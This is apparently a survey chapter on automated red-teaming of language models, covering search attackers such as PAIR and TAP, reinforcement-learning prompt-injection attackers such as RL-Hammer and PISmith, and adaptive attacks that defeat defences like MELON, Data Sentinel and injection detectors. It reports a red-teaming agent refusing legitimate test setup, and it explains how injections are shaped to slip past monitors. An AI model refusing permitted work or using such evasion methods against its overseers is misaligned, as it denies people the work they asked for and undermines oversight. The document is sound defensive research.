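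The back-and-forth seems to have mattered less than PAIR's design suggests. Most successes came on the first or second query of a conversation, and when Chao and colleagues allowed more than 50 tries, the attacker got stuck repeating itself. Against Vicuna, removing the written assessment lowered the success rate from 93% to 87%, while removing the examples lowered it to 76%. Much of PAIR's success therefore came from trying many different openings and from human-written examples.

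Chao and colleagues used Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, as the judge. In a check against three human experts, it had counted 7% of failed attacks as successes and missed 47% of real jailbreaks. PAIR scored 0% on Claude 2.1 despite many tries, so Llama Guard must rarely have counted a plain refusal as a success, and its false successes were probably borderline replies. Because it missed so many real jailbreaks, some of PAIR's success rates may be too low.

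PAIR's prompts survived a perplexity filter much better than GCG's suffixes. On Vicuna, the filter cut PAIR's success rate from 88% to 81% and GCG's from 56% to 3%. On GPT-3.5, though, PAIR's rate fell from 51% to 17%, so readable text does not always get through. The attacker had found its prompts on undefended models and did not revise them for the filter.

### TAP: branching and pruning

PAIR follows each line of attack one prompt at a time. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), in which the attacker writes several new versions of each prompt every round. The judge deletes those that no longer ask for the original goal. TAP sends the rest to the target, and the judge scores the replies from 1 to 10, where 10 is a success. If there is no success, TAP keeps the highest-scoring prompts for the next round.

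In the limerick example, the attacker might write four versions of the teacher's request. The judge deletes one that asks for a sonnet instead, which the target would readily write. The other three go to the target and score 1, 3 and 6. If TAP is set to keep two prompts, it drops the one that scored 1 and writes four new versions of each of the others. Mehrotra and colleagues set it to write four versions of each prompt and keep up to ten, for at most ten rounds.

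"Tree of Attacks" compared TAP with PAIR on 50 harmful requests, using Vicuna as the attacker for both. The table gives the share of requests on which GPT-4 judged each method successful and the average number of queries sent to the target.

| Target | TAP, success | TAP, queries | PAIR, success | PAIR, queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 98% | 11.8 | 94% | 14.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 66.4 | 0% | 60.0 |
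| GPT-4 | 90% | 28.8 | 60% | 39.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 22.5 | 44% | 47.1 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 16.2 | 78% | 40.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 116.2 | 24% | 55.0 |

TAP is clearly better than PAIR on the GPT-4 models, with more successes from fewer queries. The result for Claude 3 Opus is harder to interpret because the two methods had different query limits. PAIR apparently stopped at 60 queries per request, since it failed on every request against Llama 2 and used exactly 60.0 on average. TAP's settings allow up to 340 if the judge deletes nothing (4 in the first round, 16 in the second and 40 in each of the other eight). TAP could therefore query a resistant target many more times than PAIR.

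Mehrotra and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time to see which helped, with GPT-4 Turbo as the target. Without branching, the success rate fell from 84% to 48%, even though they repeated the search 40 times for each request to make up for the smaller number of prompts. When they kept branching but did not delete off-topic prompts, the success rate was 72% and the average number of queries rose from 22.5 to 55.4. Off-topic prompts waste queries and can fill all ten places, pushing out the on-topic prompts.

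The success rates in this table aren't comparable with those in PAIR's own paper, which used different requests, a different judge and a different attacker. Such choices can change the results considerably. For example, GCG's success rate on the same Llama 2 model was 54% in an earlier version of the PAIR paper, from which Mehrotra and colleagues took their figure, and 2% in the later version.

*Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) uses TAP as the starting point for an attacker that writes in the voices of different personas. It describes TAP as a beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best candidates at each step.

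### Mutating jailbreaks that people wrote

Another group of methods evolves jailbreaks already circulating online. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *GPTFUZZER*, borrowed the idea from fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it altered inputs until it crashes. They had noticed that a jailbreak that no longer worked on an updated ChatGPT worked again when they added text at the beginning. Their program automates such changes. It starts with 77 human-written templates, each with a gap for the harmful question. It picks a template, has ChatGPT alter it, inserts a question, and keeps the new template if the target model complies. ChatGPT can write a new template in a similar style, merge two templates, or add text to, shorten or rephrase an existing one.

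Choosing which template to alter is a problem of its own, since a program that always picks the best one so far will soon be producing near-copies of it. One standard answer is to give each template the score

score = average success + c × √(2 ln N / (n + 1)),

where N is the number of rounds so far, n is how often the program has picked this template, and c sets how much to favour neglected ones. Take c = 1 and N = 100. A template that has averaged 0.6 over 50 picks scores 1.02, while one that has averaged 0.3 over 5 picks scores 1.54, so the program tries the second. GPTFuzzer applies a similar score to a family tree of templates. It sometimes picks an ancestor instead of the newest descendant, and gives smaller rewards to long lines of descent so that no single family takes over.

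The best human-written template already worked on 99 of 100 questions against both ChatGPT and Vicuna, which left GPTFuzzer little to improve. Llama 2 was a better test, because the best template worked on only 20 questions and all 77 templates together worked on only 54. Yu and colleagues report success rates above 90% on both ChatGPT and Llama 2, even when GPTFuzzer started from templates that had failed.

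*AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) starts from a single well-known human jailbreak, DAN ("Do Anything Now"), which tells the model to play a character with no restrictions. A language model rewrites this prompt in many ways. AutoDAN then scores each version with the same loss as GCG, so it needs the target's token probabilities. It carries the best versions unchanged into the next generation, swaps sentences among the others, and has a language model rewrite some of them. It also gives each word the average score of the prompts that contain it, and replaces words with high-scoring near-synonyms.

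On 520 harmful requests to Llama 2, AutoDAN succeeded on 61%, GCG on 45% and the original DAN prompt on 2%, counting any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. When a GPT model checked the replies, AutoDAN's rate was 66%. AutoDAN's prompts had an average perplexity of 54, compared with 1,028 for GCG's. A perplexity filter reduced GCG's success rate on Llama 2 to zero and left AutoDAN's unchanged. Liu and colleagues also measured what each part of AutoDAN contributed. A basic version that started from a plain instruction to answer every query succeeded on 27% of requests. Starting from DAN instead raised this to 42%, even though DAN almost never worked by itself. Adding rewriting by a language model raised it to 56%, and adding the word-level search raised it to 61%.

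### Rainbow Teaming: keeping the best attack of each kind

All these methods look for whatever works, so they tend to lose variety as they improve, as Gopher did with its "invisible" questions. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) made variety part of the goal. Its method builds on MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that sorts candidates into a grid and keeps only the best one in each cell. A new attack competes only with the one already in its cell, so a strong attack of one kind can't displace a weaker attack of another kind.

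Rainbow Teaming fills a grid of 100 cells, one for each pairing of ten categories of harm with ten styles of attack. As a simplified example, suppose a model refuses to write limericks and sonnets, and the grid has a row for each and columns for role-play and misspelling. The program picks an existing prompt at random, such as a role-play request for a limerick. It then picks a different cell to fill, such as misspelled requests for a sonnet, choosing cells with weak attacks more often. A language model changes the prompt's subject to a sonnet and then its style to misspelling. If the result is too similar to the original, the program discards it. Otherwise the target model replies, and a judge compares that reply with the target's reply to the cell's current prompt. The program keeps whichever prompt drew the less safe reply.

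The judge compares two replies instead of scoring each one, because a search soon reaches the top score on any fixed scale, after which the scores can't show further improvement. It votes several times, with the replies shown in both orders, so that their order doesn't decide the result.

After 2,000 rounds, GPT-4 judged that about 92% of the prompts in the grid succeeded against Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These rates aren't comparable to PAIR's, because they count only the surviving prompts, each the best of about 20 attempts for its cell. They measure how well the program filled the grid rather than how often an attempt works. The program did better than a version that wrote every prompt from scratch and a version that altered prompts only within their own cells, so an attack that works for one kind of harm is evidently a useful starting point for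 another.

People have to choose the rows and columns in advance, so the program can't add an eleventh style. Samvelyan and colleagues also wrote examples of each style for the model to follow. A follow-up, *RainbowPlus* (2025), keeps every prompt that is good enough, rather than one per cell. This gives more variety within each cell, but the categories are still fixed.

### Old tactics in new words

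The attacks these programs found are readable, and most work by changing the apparent situation, so that the target plays a character, answers someone who claims authority, or treats the request as part of a lesson or a story. Role-play accounted for 82 of PAIR's 88 successes on Vicuna.

People used all of these tactics before the programs did. The overlap is partly a result of how researchers built the attackers. PAIR's instructions name its three tactics, GPTFuzzer starts with 77 human-written templates, AutoDAN starts with DAN, and Rainbow Teaming uses a list of styles. The experiments show that a language model can adapt known tactics to new requests quickly and with little effort, and can sometimes revive one that had stopped working. They are poor evidence on whether a model could invent a tactic, because the experiments did little to encourage it.

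*RedAgent* (2024) describes an attacker that stores strategies which have worked before. It reports 290 novel jailbreak cases on six models, with a success rate above 90% and fewer than five queries on average, though a novel case can still be an old strategy applied to a new request. More interestingly, it found that the most effective strategies varied with the model and the harmful goal, so an attacker gains from choosing its strategy to fit both.

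### Agents that choose from a catalogue

By 2026, researchers had published so many attacks that choosing among them took a lot of work, and agents began to do it. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes one such agent from the security company Dreadnode. A person states in plain language what to test, and the agent chooses methods from its library, runs them and reports the results. The library has more than 45 attack methods, more than 450 transforms (ways of altering a prompt, such as translating or encoding it) and more than 130 scoring methods.

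Dheekonda and colleagues tested the agent on Llama 4 Scout, an open model that Meta released in April 2025, with 68 goals. The agent combined TAP with Crescendo, which starts with harmless questions and escalates over several turns, and Graph of Attacks with Pruning, a newer method of prompt refinement. It also used four transforms: role-play, a claim that the model is in a special educational mode, translation, and Base64 encoding. In about three hours, it ran 674 attacks with 7,727 tries, without anyone writing code. They reported a success rate of 85%.

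The 85% figure is probably too high. Of the 674 attacks, the study labels 401 as full jailbreaks, 20 as partial and 253 as refusals, so 62% achieved at least a partial jailbreak. The 85% matches the 573 "findings" of any severity. Since only 421 attacks got past a refusal, at least 152 of those findings must be refusals, and exactly 152 findings are rated "low". The success rates for individual methods, 96% for TAP and 100% for the other two, cannot average to 85%, so they must count something else, perhaps goals reached at least once.

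The results are also uncertain because the same model, Kimi K2, wrote the attacks and judged the replies. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that such judges can mistake a reply full of warnings for a jailbreak. Even the runs without a transform used one of the three methods to refine the prompt, so no test shows how the target would have answered a plain request. Some goals may have needed no attack. One of the highest-scoring findings, for example, was a job advertisement with gendered wording.

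Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* notes that results on a mid-sized open model from 2025 are weak evidence about current frontier models. The three hours also covered only a small part of the library, and the team expects a full assessment to take days. Nobody has formally compared the agent with expert testers. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that skilled people are still better at long-range planning, context-dependent social engineering, and targets with little history of attacks. A catalogue of known attacks helps least in these cases. The study is good evidence that agents make known attacks much faster to run, but it provides no evidence that they find new ones.

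### Does a more capable model make a better attacker?

In the PAIR paper, Chao and colleagues ran the same loop against Vicuna with three attacker models, and the one they list as by far the largest, GPT-3.5, did worst. It succeeded on 69% of requests, compared with 88% for Mixtral and 78% for Vicuna itself, and needed nearly three times as many queries per success as Mixtral. They suggest that GPT-3.5's safety training interfered, and that it was harder to make it follow the required output format. Three attackers and one target are too few to establish a trend, but they do show that an attacker's success depends on its compliance with the task as well as its capability.

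Dreadnode's agent also sometimes refused to set up a legitimate test because the model running it treated the goal as harmful. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that this was why the study used a Kimi model. He said that the most heavily safety-trained frontier models refuse to write attacks involving sensitive subjects such as self-harm or biological weapons, so a developer may not be able to use its most capable model to test the areas it most wants to check.

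An attacker model may also need to write the code that sends its attack. *AIRTBench* (2025) tests whether models can carry out an attack by themselves, including this step. In one logged attempt, a Llama 4 model wrote a script that asked the target for a program with a known type of security flaw, but received only a message that the request or the code was invalid. The model had worked out how to reach the target and what to ask for, but still had to find wording the target would accept.

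## Attackers trained by reinforcement learning against a fixed target, 2022 to 2026

PAIR and TAP start from scratch with every request. They don't update the attacker model, so anything learned about a target is lost when the run ends. Reinforcement learning stores that information in the attacker's weights. The developer runs the search once, during training, and the attacker can then write attacks for new goals without first querying the target. The Gopher attacker that kept asking about invisibility was an early example from 2022.

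Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, counted the queries attackers sent to the target in a prompt injection test with 1,700 cases. TAP averaged 48.3 queries per case, or 82,110 in all. Their own trained attacker, also called PISmith, used 15,000 queries in training and then ten per case, or 32,000 in all. It wrote those ten attacks without seeing any of the target's replies. At these rates, PISmith uses fewer queries than TAP only when there are more than about 390 cases, so search is still more efficient for testing a few goals.

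### How the attacker learns from a group of attempts

The attacker is a language model that receives a goal and writes an attack against a target whose weights stay fixed. For a prompt injection, a program places the attack in a tool output, runs the target, and returns a reward of 1 if the target carries out the goal and 0 otherwise.

Most recent attackers learn from these rewards by Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). An older method, PPO, needs a second model to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO avoids this by having the attacker make several attempts at the same goal and comparing them with one another. If attempt i earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is

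Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose the goal is to make an agent add a calendar entry called "hello", and two attacks in a group of eight succeed. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each failure has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The update makes the attacker more likely to write the two successful attacks and less likely to write the other six. Every token in an attack gets the same advantage, so a single group can't show which words caused the success. Over many groups, wording that recurs in successful attacks becomes more likely.

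Standard GRPO has two limits on how fast the attacker changes. Once an update has made a successful attack more likely by a set percentage (20% in PISmith), GRPO gives no credit for making it even more likely. GRPO also subtracts a penalty, the KL term, that grows as the attacker's writing drifts from that of the starting model.

### When every attempt fails

If all eight attempts fail, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing. (A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) If one attempt in a thousand succeeds against a target, a group of eight contains a success only 0.8% of the time, and a batch of eight such groups only about 6% of the time. Researchers call this the sparse-reward problem, and it is worst on the most robust targets, which developers most want to test.

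*RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) reports that an attacker trained with plain GRPO succeeded about 60% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with no special defence. Against commercial models and models trained to resist injection, its success rate stayed near zero even after long training. Training against Llama first did not help, because the attacker learned tricks specific to that model and still earned almost no reward when training moved on to GPT-4o.

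Developers using reinforcement learning for other tasks, such as mathematics, can begin with easier problems. Yin and colleagues point out that this is harder when training attackers, since the difficulty comes mainly from the target and its defences.

### RL-Hammer: an easy target beside the hard one

Wen and colleagues got around the problem with RL-Hammer, which trains the attacker against a robust target and an easy one at the same time. The reward is the fraction of targets that the attack breaks, so with two targets it is 0, 0.5 or 1.

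Suppose two of eight attempts break the easy target and none breaks the robust one. The rewards are 0.5, 0.5 and six zeros. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the smaller scale, so the advantages are again +1.73 and −0.58, and the attacker can learn from a group that would have provided no training signal on the robust target alone. Now suppose one of those two attempts also breaks the robust target. It gets an advantage of +2.33, the other gets +0.90, and the failures get −0.54. Training now pushes the attacker towards attacks that work on both targets. In Wen and colleagues' comparison, training on the robust target alone produced almost no reward throughout, while joint training eventually produced high rewards on both. Replacing the fractional reward with an all-or-nothing one made learning much slower and the final attacks weaker.

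They also removed the KL penalty, because an attacker doesn't need to stay close to a general-purpose assistant, and even a small penalty noticeably lowered its rewards. They rewarded the attacker only when it enclosed its attack in set markers, which stopped it from writing extremely long and repetitive text. When they gave separate credit for the markers, the attacker learned to produce them and neglected the attack.

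Wen and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B as the attacker and gave it no example attacks to start from. They trained a separate copy against each target, using InjecAgent for both training and testing. In this benchmark, a tool output contains an instruction to take a harmful action, and a program checks whether the agent makes the requested tool call with the right details. The table gives the share of 100 test cases in which the attack succeeded. The middle column gives the best result among fixed prompts, an untrained Llama attacker and, for some targets, GCG.

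| Target | Best other attack | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 21% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 3% | 98% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 83% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0% | 77% |

Wen and colleagues report figures below 80% for RL-Hammer on GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, although they write that it reaches at least 80% on every target. For GPT-5, they also trained against GPT-5-mini. Some attackers worked on models they had not trained against, but many did not.

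RL-Hammer's results against Meta-SecAlign and the OpenAI models matter most for defences. Meta trained Meta-SecAlign to follow the user's instruction over an injected one, and OpenAI trained its models on the instruction hierarchy. Both defences had looked strong against fixed attacks, but RL-Hammer shows that those attacks had low success rates largely because they were weak.

The test is weaker evidence about the attacker's performance on new goals than it seems. InjecAgent's 510 cases pair 17 user tasks with 30 attacker instructions, and *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026), which uses RL-Hammer to test a defence, reports that a random 310 of these cases went into training. Each instruction therefore appears in about ten training cases, so the attacker has already practised almost every instruction in the test set, paired with a different user task.

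In a second agent test, RL-Hammer succeeded in 51% of cases on GPT-4o and 26% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agents carried out the same instructions only 63% and 40% of the time when the user gave them directly, so RL-Hammer's rates are closer to the limit than they look. Wen and colleagues also trained RL-Hammer for jailbreaks, and it succeeded on 99% of harmful requests to GPT-4o and 97% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Jailbreak-R1, another trained attacker, succeeded on 47% and 3% with ten tries per request.

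RL-Hammer's attacks are ordinary sentences, so a perplexity filter caught none of them, compared with 85% of GCG's. Two detectors built for prompt injection caught 16% and 17%, and GPT-4o-mini, used as a detector, caught 85%. When Wen and colleagues added a reward for getting past GPT-4o-mini, none of the four detectors caught any attacks, and the attack still succeeded in 97% of cases. The target in this experiment appears to have been the undefended Llama model, judging by its scores on the fixed prompts. Evading a detector while also attacking a robust target may be harder.

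Training an attacker this way takes many queries. With Wen and colleagues' settings, eight attempts at each of 310 goals over 40 passes make 99,200 attempts, each sent to both targets. They warn that a provider may notice this traffic and ban the account, though that is less of an obstacle for a developer testing its own model.

### Why a reward for success favours repetition

An RL-Hammer attacker tends to settle on one pattern for every goal. One run settled on polite requests, and another on commands to drop the original task. Sometimes the pattern is a fixed opening and closing around the goal, and Wen and colleagues note that someone could then reuse those sentences without the attacker model.

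The reward favors an attacker that settles on one technique. Suppose role-play works 60% of the time and a claim of authority works 50%. An attacker that alternates between them earns an average reward of 0.55 per attempt, while one that only uses role-play earns 0.60. Training therefore pushes out the claim of authority, even though the developer would want to know about both. Luck also matters, because whichever technique succeeds first becomes more common in the next group, which leaves fewer attempts that could discover another.

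To remedy this, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, also rewarded the attacker for prompts that differed in wording and meaning from those it had already written. Repeating a successful prompt then brought a smaller and smaller reward, so training favored new ones. They reported a wider range of effective prompts than ordinary reinforcement learning produced, including some that drew toxic replies from a Llama 2 model trained to avoid them.

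In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI used a language model to write many different goals and a grader for each, which suits the wide range of goals in prompt injection. The attacker then makes several attempts at each goal, one after another, and can see its earlier ones. It gets a higher reward for an attack that both succeeds and differs from those earlier attempts. For example, if the goal is to get a reply in French and the first attempt posed as a note from the developer, rewording the note would get a lower reward than posing as a translation exercise. Beutel and colleagues found the attacks considerably more varied than those of earlier methods, and still effective. OpenAI later classed this work and PISmith among attackers trained on narrow goals in few environments.

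Both remedies depend on how the program measures difference. Wen and colleagues tried several measures on RL-Hammer, and the attacker learned to satisfy them with superficial changes. When they rewarded low word overlap, the overlap score fell from 0.56 to 0.02 with no loss of success, but largely because the attacker changed capitalization and swapped words. When they rewarded differences in meaning, it put an irrelevant question in front of the same attack. A study by He and colleagues found that RL-Hammer and PISmith both keep repeating techniques.

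### PISmith: learning from rare successes

PISmith trains an attacker against the robust target alone and is designed to learn more from the few attempts that succeed. It addresses the problem that an attacker can stop exploring too early. Exploration is measured by entropy, which is high when the attacker spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and close to zero when it always writes the same thing. When Yin and colleagues trained an attacker with plain GRPO against Meta-SecAlign-8B, its entropy collapsed. The attacker copied the details of a few lucky successes, its attempts became more alike, and it stopped finding anything new.

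The KL penalty might seem to prevent this, because it can be split into two parts:

KL(attacker, starting model) = −H(attacker) + H(attacker, starting model).

H(attacker) is the attacker's entropy, so reducing the penalty favours varied attacks. But the cross-entropy term pulls the attacker back towards a starting model that has learned little about attacks. PISmith drops the cross-entropy and keeps an entropy bonus. The bonus applies only while entropy is below 0.5, because the attacker could otherwise earn it by writing random text. It also shrinks as more attempts succeed, so the attacker tries a wide range of attacks at first and later concentrates on those that succeed.

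PISmith's other change is to multiply the advantage of each success by a factor that is larger when successes are rare. If r̄, the share of attempts that succeed, is below one half, the factor is

γ = 1 + 4 × (0.5 − r̄)/0.5.

With two successes in eight attempts, r̄ is 0.25 and γ is 3, so each success counts +5.20 instead of +1.73, while each failure still counts −0.58. The reasoning is that a success reveals a weakness, while a failure rules out only one of very many wordings. When half the attempts succeed, γ falls to 1. If no attempt in a group succeeds, γ has no success to multiply, and only the entropy bonus can help, by making a lucky attempt more likely later.

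Yin and colleagues trained an attacker based on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using 100 question-answering examples. They tested it on 13 benchmarks, which covered document retrieval and long texts as well as question answering. The injected goals included adding a phishing link and falsely telling the user that a subscription had expired. The table shows average success rates against Meta-SecAlign-8B, for a single attempt and for at least one success in ten attempts.

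| Attacker | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 5% | 13% |
| RL-Hammer | 48% | 70% |
| PISmith without the entropy bonus | 9% | not reported |
| PISmith without the extra weight on successes | 57% | not reported |
| PISmith | 87% | 100% |

The entropy bonus clearly accounts for most of the improvement, and the extra weight helps little without it. TAP and PAIR reached 11% and 16% on the same cases, despite querying the target more than 40 times per case.

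PISmith's lead over RL-Hammer depends on the task. It is largest on long documents where the user has asked for only the answer (61% versus 1% on one such benchmark). On InjecAgent, the two are almost equal against Meta-SecAlign-8B (99% and 98%) and fairly close against GPT-5-nano (95% and 86%).

People also gave the attacker much of its technique. On the 13 benchmarks, its instructions were to present the injected task as a recent official update to the user's request. RL-Hammer and plain GRPO received the same instructions in this comparison. The gap between the attackers shows that training made the technique far more effective, but the experiment didn't test whether an attacker would have come up with it unaided.

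AgentDojo was harder, because the agent has to choose the right tool and fill in exact details, sometimes over several steps. PISmith succeeded there in 62% of single attempts on GPT-4o-mini and 24% on GPT-5-nano, compared with 23% and 2% for the best fixed attacks. Adding tasks from a second benchmark to its training raised its success rate on GPT-5-nano to 52%, so part of the shortfall came from narrow training. PISmith was trained on AgentDojo's office tasks and tested on the full benchmark, which includes them, so these rates may be somewhat higher than they would be on new tasks.

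Yin and colleagues also tested seven add-on defences on an ordinary Qwen3 model. Three of them, including a reminder of the user's instruction placed after the untrusted text, left PISmith's single-attempt success rate at 91% or 92%, about the same as with no defence. The two that helped most, DataFilter and DataSentinel, cut it to 49% and 52%, but the model's accuracy on ordinary tasks fell from 74% to 63% and 55%.

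Against weak defences, search sometimes did better than a trained attacker. A search that rewrites each attack using a list of known strategies succeeded in 99% of cases with no defence and 58% against DataFilter, compared with 92% and 49% for a single attempt by PISmith, which was trained. The comparison favours the search, which had feedback from the target on each case. With ten attempts, PISmith did better against every defence.

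### Harder targets and other rewards

Yin and colleagues were comparing their own method with a rival's. *AutoDojo* also compared its own attack with rivals, testing both trained attackers on defended GPT-4o-mini agents. Both did better against nearly every defence when trained for as long as their inventors had recommended, rather than for a smaller amount equal to AutoDojo's, and PISmith improved a lot. AutoDojo's attack was still the strongest against eight defences. A trained attacker's score evidently depends a good deal on how much training it gets, so a low score from a short run is weak evidence that a defence works.

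More training can't help if no attempt ever succeeds. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that both RL-Hammer and PISmith find no working attack on frontier models and so receive no reward. RL-Hammer's 72% on GPT-5 is therefore a poor guide to how it would do on the models that came a year later. Adding an easier target helps only if some of the attacks that work on it also work on the hard one. Researchers still use RL-Hammer on the newer models. *Heads of Security* (2026) trained an RL-Hammer attacker against GPT-5.6-Luna, with an undefended open model, GPT-OSS-20B, as the easy target.

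Another response is to change the reward so that it distinguishes between failed attempts. In *Learning to Inject* (2026), Chen, Zhang and Tramer train an attacker to write suffixes. Random suffixes almost never trigger the exact tool call that an injection needs, so the researchers score candidates with a learned reward based on comparisons. In principle, this lets the attacker learn which failed suffixes came closer. GCG gets similar guidance from the probability of an affirmative opening, but *Learning to Inject* argues that this suits injections poorly because a model may become more compliant and still not make the right tool call.

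Their attacker, AutoInject, succeeded in 21.88% of cases on Meta-SecAlign-70B, where fixed templates failed completely. This is far below RL-Hammer's rates on Meta-SecAlign, but AutoInject works with much less access to the target and its tasks, and with fewer queries. He and colleagues describe it as learning during the attack itself, from the target's responses on the task, so it loses some of the advantage of training in advance.

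### OpenAI's attacker for the Atlas browser

OpenAI had far more information to use because it can read its own models' private reasoning. Its December 2025 post *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* describes an attacker trained to find injections against the agent in its Atlas browser. That agent reads web pages and can click and type in the user's accounts, so an injection in an email or a shared document could lead it to send messages or move money.

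The attacker is a frontier model trained by reinforcement learning. While reasoning about an attack, it can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on the draft and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker can revise and retest the draft several times before submitting a final version. For example, if the record showed that the agent noticed an instruction in an email but decided it was unrelated to the user's request, the attacker could tie the instruction to that request in the next draft. An outside attacker would at best see that the email had no effect.

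This probably eases the sparse-reward problem. Even if the final reward is all or nothing, an attacker that has corrected its draft several times is more likely to earn it, so fewer groups should consist only of failures. OpenAI gives a related reason for using reinforcement learning, which is that the harmful tasks take many steps and the attacker learns only at the end whether it has succeeded.

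OpenAI says this attacker could lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, whereas most earlier automated attackers had produced simple failures, such as a set phrase or a single unwanted tool call. In the example OpenAI published, the attacker places an email in the user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the chief executive. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email, takes the instructions as genuine, and resigns on the user's behalf instead of writing the reply.

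OpenAI also reports attack strategies that had not appeared in its human testing or in outside reports. It doesn't describe them, so outsiders can't judge whether they were new techniques or known ones in new settings. The resignation email shows a serious consequence, but passing off instructions in an email as legitimate is a familiar kind of injection.

OpenAI trained the browser agent on the attacks, prioritizing those that currently worked, and had released the resulting model to all Atlas users by the time of the post. It also used the records of successful attacks to improve the surrounding safeguards, such as monitoring and the safety instructions in the agent's context. The post gives no success rates from before or after the update, so it is unclear how much safer the agent became. OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved, and it plans to keep repeating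 the cycle of attack and retraining. With GPT-Red, it later trained the attacker and its targets at the same time.

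## Adaptive attacks and human competitions in 2025

RL-Hammer and PISmith broke defences that had looked strong in their developers' own tests. In those tests, developers usually ran the defence against a fixed list of attacks that had worked on earlier models, or against a standard program such as GCG or TAP without adapting it to the defence. Attacks on a fixed list are easy to block because they are older than the defence, and developers have often trained or tuned the defence on similar ones.

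In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences using attackers that adapted to each one and had large computing budgets. Attack success rates had been near zero in the original evaluations of most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The team came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions.

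### Propose, score, select, update

Nasr and colleagues describe all their attackers as versions of one loop. The attacker proposes some candidate attacks, scores them by trying them on the target, selects the most promising, and updates whatever it will use to write the next batch. In GCG, for example, the gradient proposes token swaps, the exact loss scores them, and the best swap updates the suffix. The team used four attackers:

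- The gradient attacker was GCG itself, which they ran against only one defence.
- The reinforcement learning attacker made five tries per session and saw the target's reply and a score after each. It ran 32 sessions per goal and learned from them by GRPO. It also received the method section of the paper describing the defence.
- The search attacker resembled Rainbow Teaming. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attempts after seeing how the target had responded, and another model scored the results from 1 to 10, so that the search could tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. A grid kept the best attempts of different lengths and degrees of diversity. Each search could use up to 800 queries.
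- The human attackers were more than 500 people competing for $20,000 in prizes, in 40 challenges built from AgentDojo.

### Why the defences failed

Three of the defences add text to the prompt. Spotlighting puts delimiters around parts of the input, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the target, the search attacker got past Spotlighting in 99% of scenarios and Prompt Sandwiching in 95%. A common technique was to present the injected task as something the agent had to do before it could finish the user's task. Repeating the user's request doesn't help against this, because the injected task is presented as a step towards fulfilling that request. The third defence, RPO, adds text optimised to block jailbreaks. The reinforcement learning attacker succeeded against it 98% of the time, and GCG succeeded 96% of the time.

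Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign train the model on attacks prepared in advance. The reinforcement learning attacker succeeded every time against the first two, and against StruQ it usually did so by imitating a system message. Meta-SecAlign had reported a 2% success rate for AgentDojo's fixed attack, but the search attacker reached 96%. Nasr and colleagues point out that in image recognition, too, training on a fixed set of attacks gave little protection, while training against attacks optimised during training gave real robustness, though only to the kinds of attack it covered.

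Four more defences are detectors that flag suspicious text. The search attacker could see each detector's confidence score and learned to write injections that looked like ordinary office notices. A detector strict enough to catch these would also flag many harmless messages.

The last two defences depend on a test that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the untrusted text, and flags the text if the model fails. The reinforcement learning attacker evaded this check by redefining the user's task instead of openly replacing it.

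MELON runs the agent a second time with a request to summarise the tool outputs, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls again. Suppose a restaurant's web page contains an instruction to add a calendar entry called "hello". If the agent adds the entry both when choosing a restaurant and when summarising the page, the instruction evidently came from the page. But an attacker can write the injection to apply only when the agent is choosing a restaurant, so that the second run doesn't trigger the alarm. On a Llama model, the search attacker succeeded in 76% of scenarios without information about how MELON worked. Given that information, it soon found this conditional trick and succeeded in 95%.

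The table shows AgentDojo results for the defences that can be added to any model. Success rates are the share of scenarios in which the attack worked. For the search attack, only successes within 800 queries count.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
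| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI detector | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

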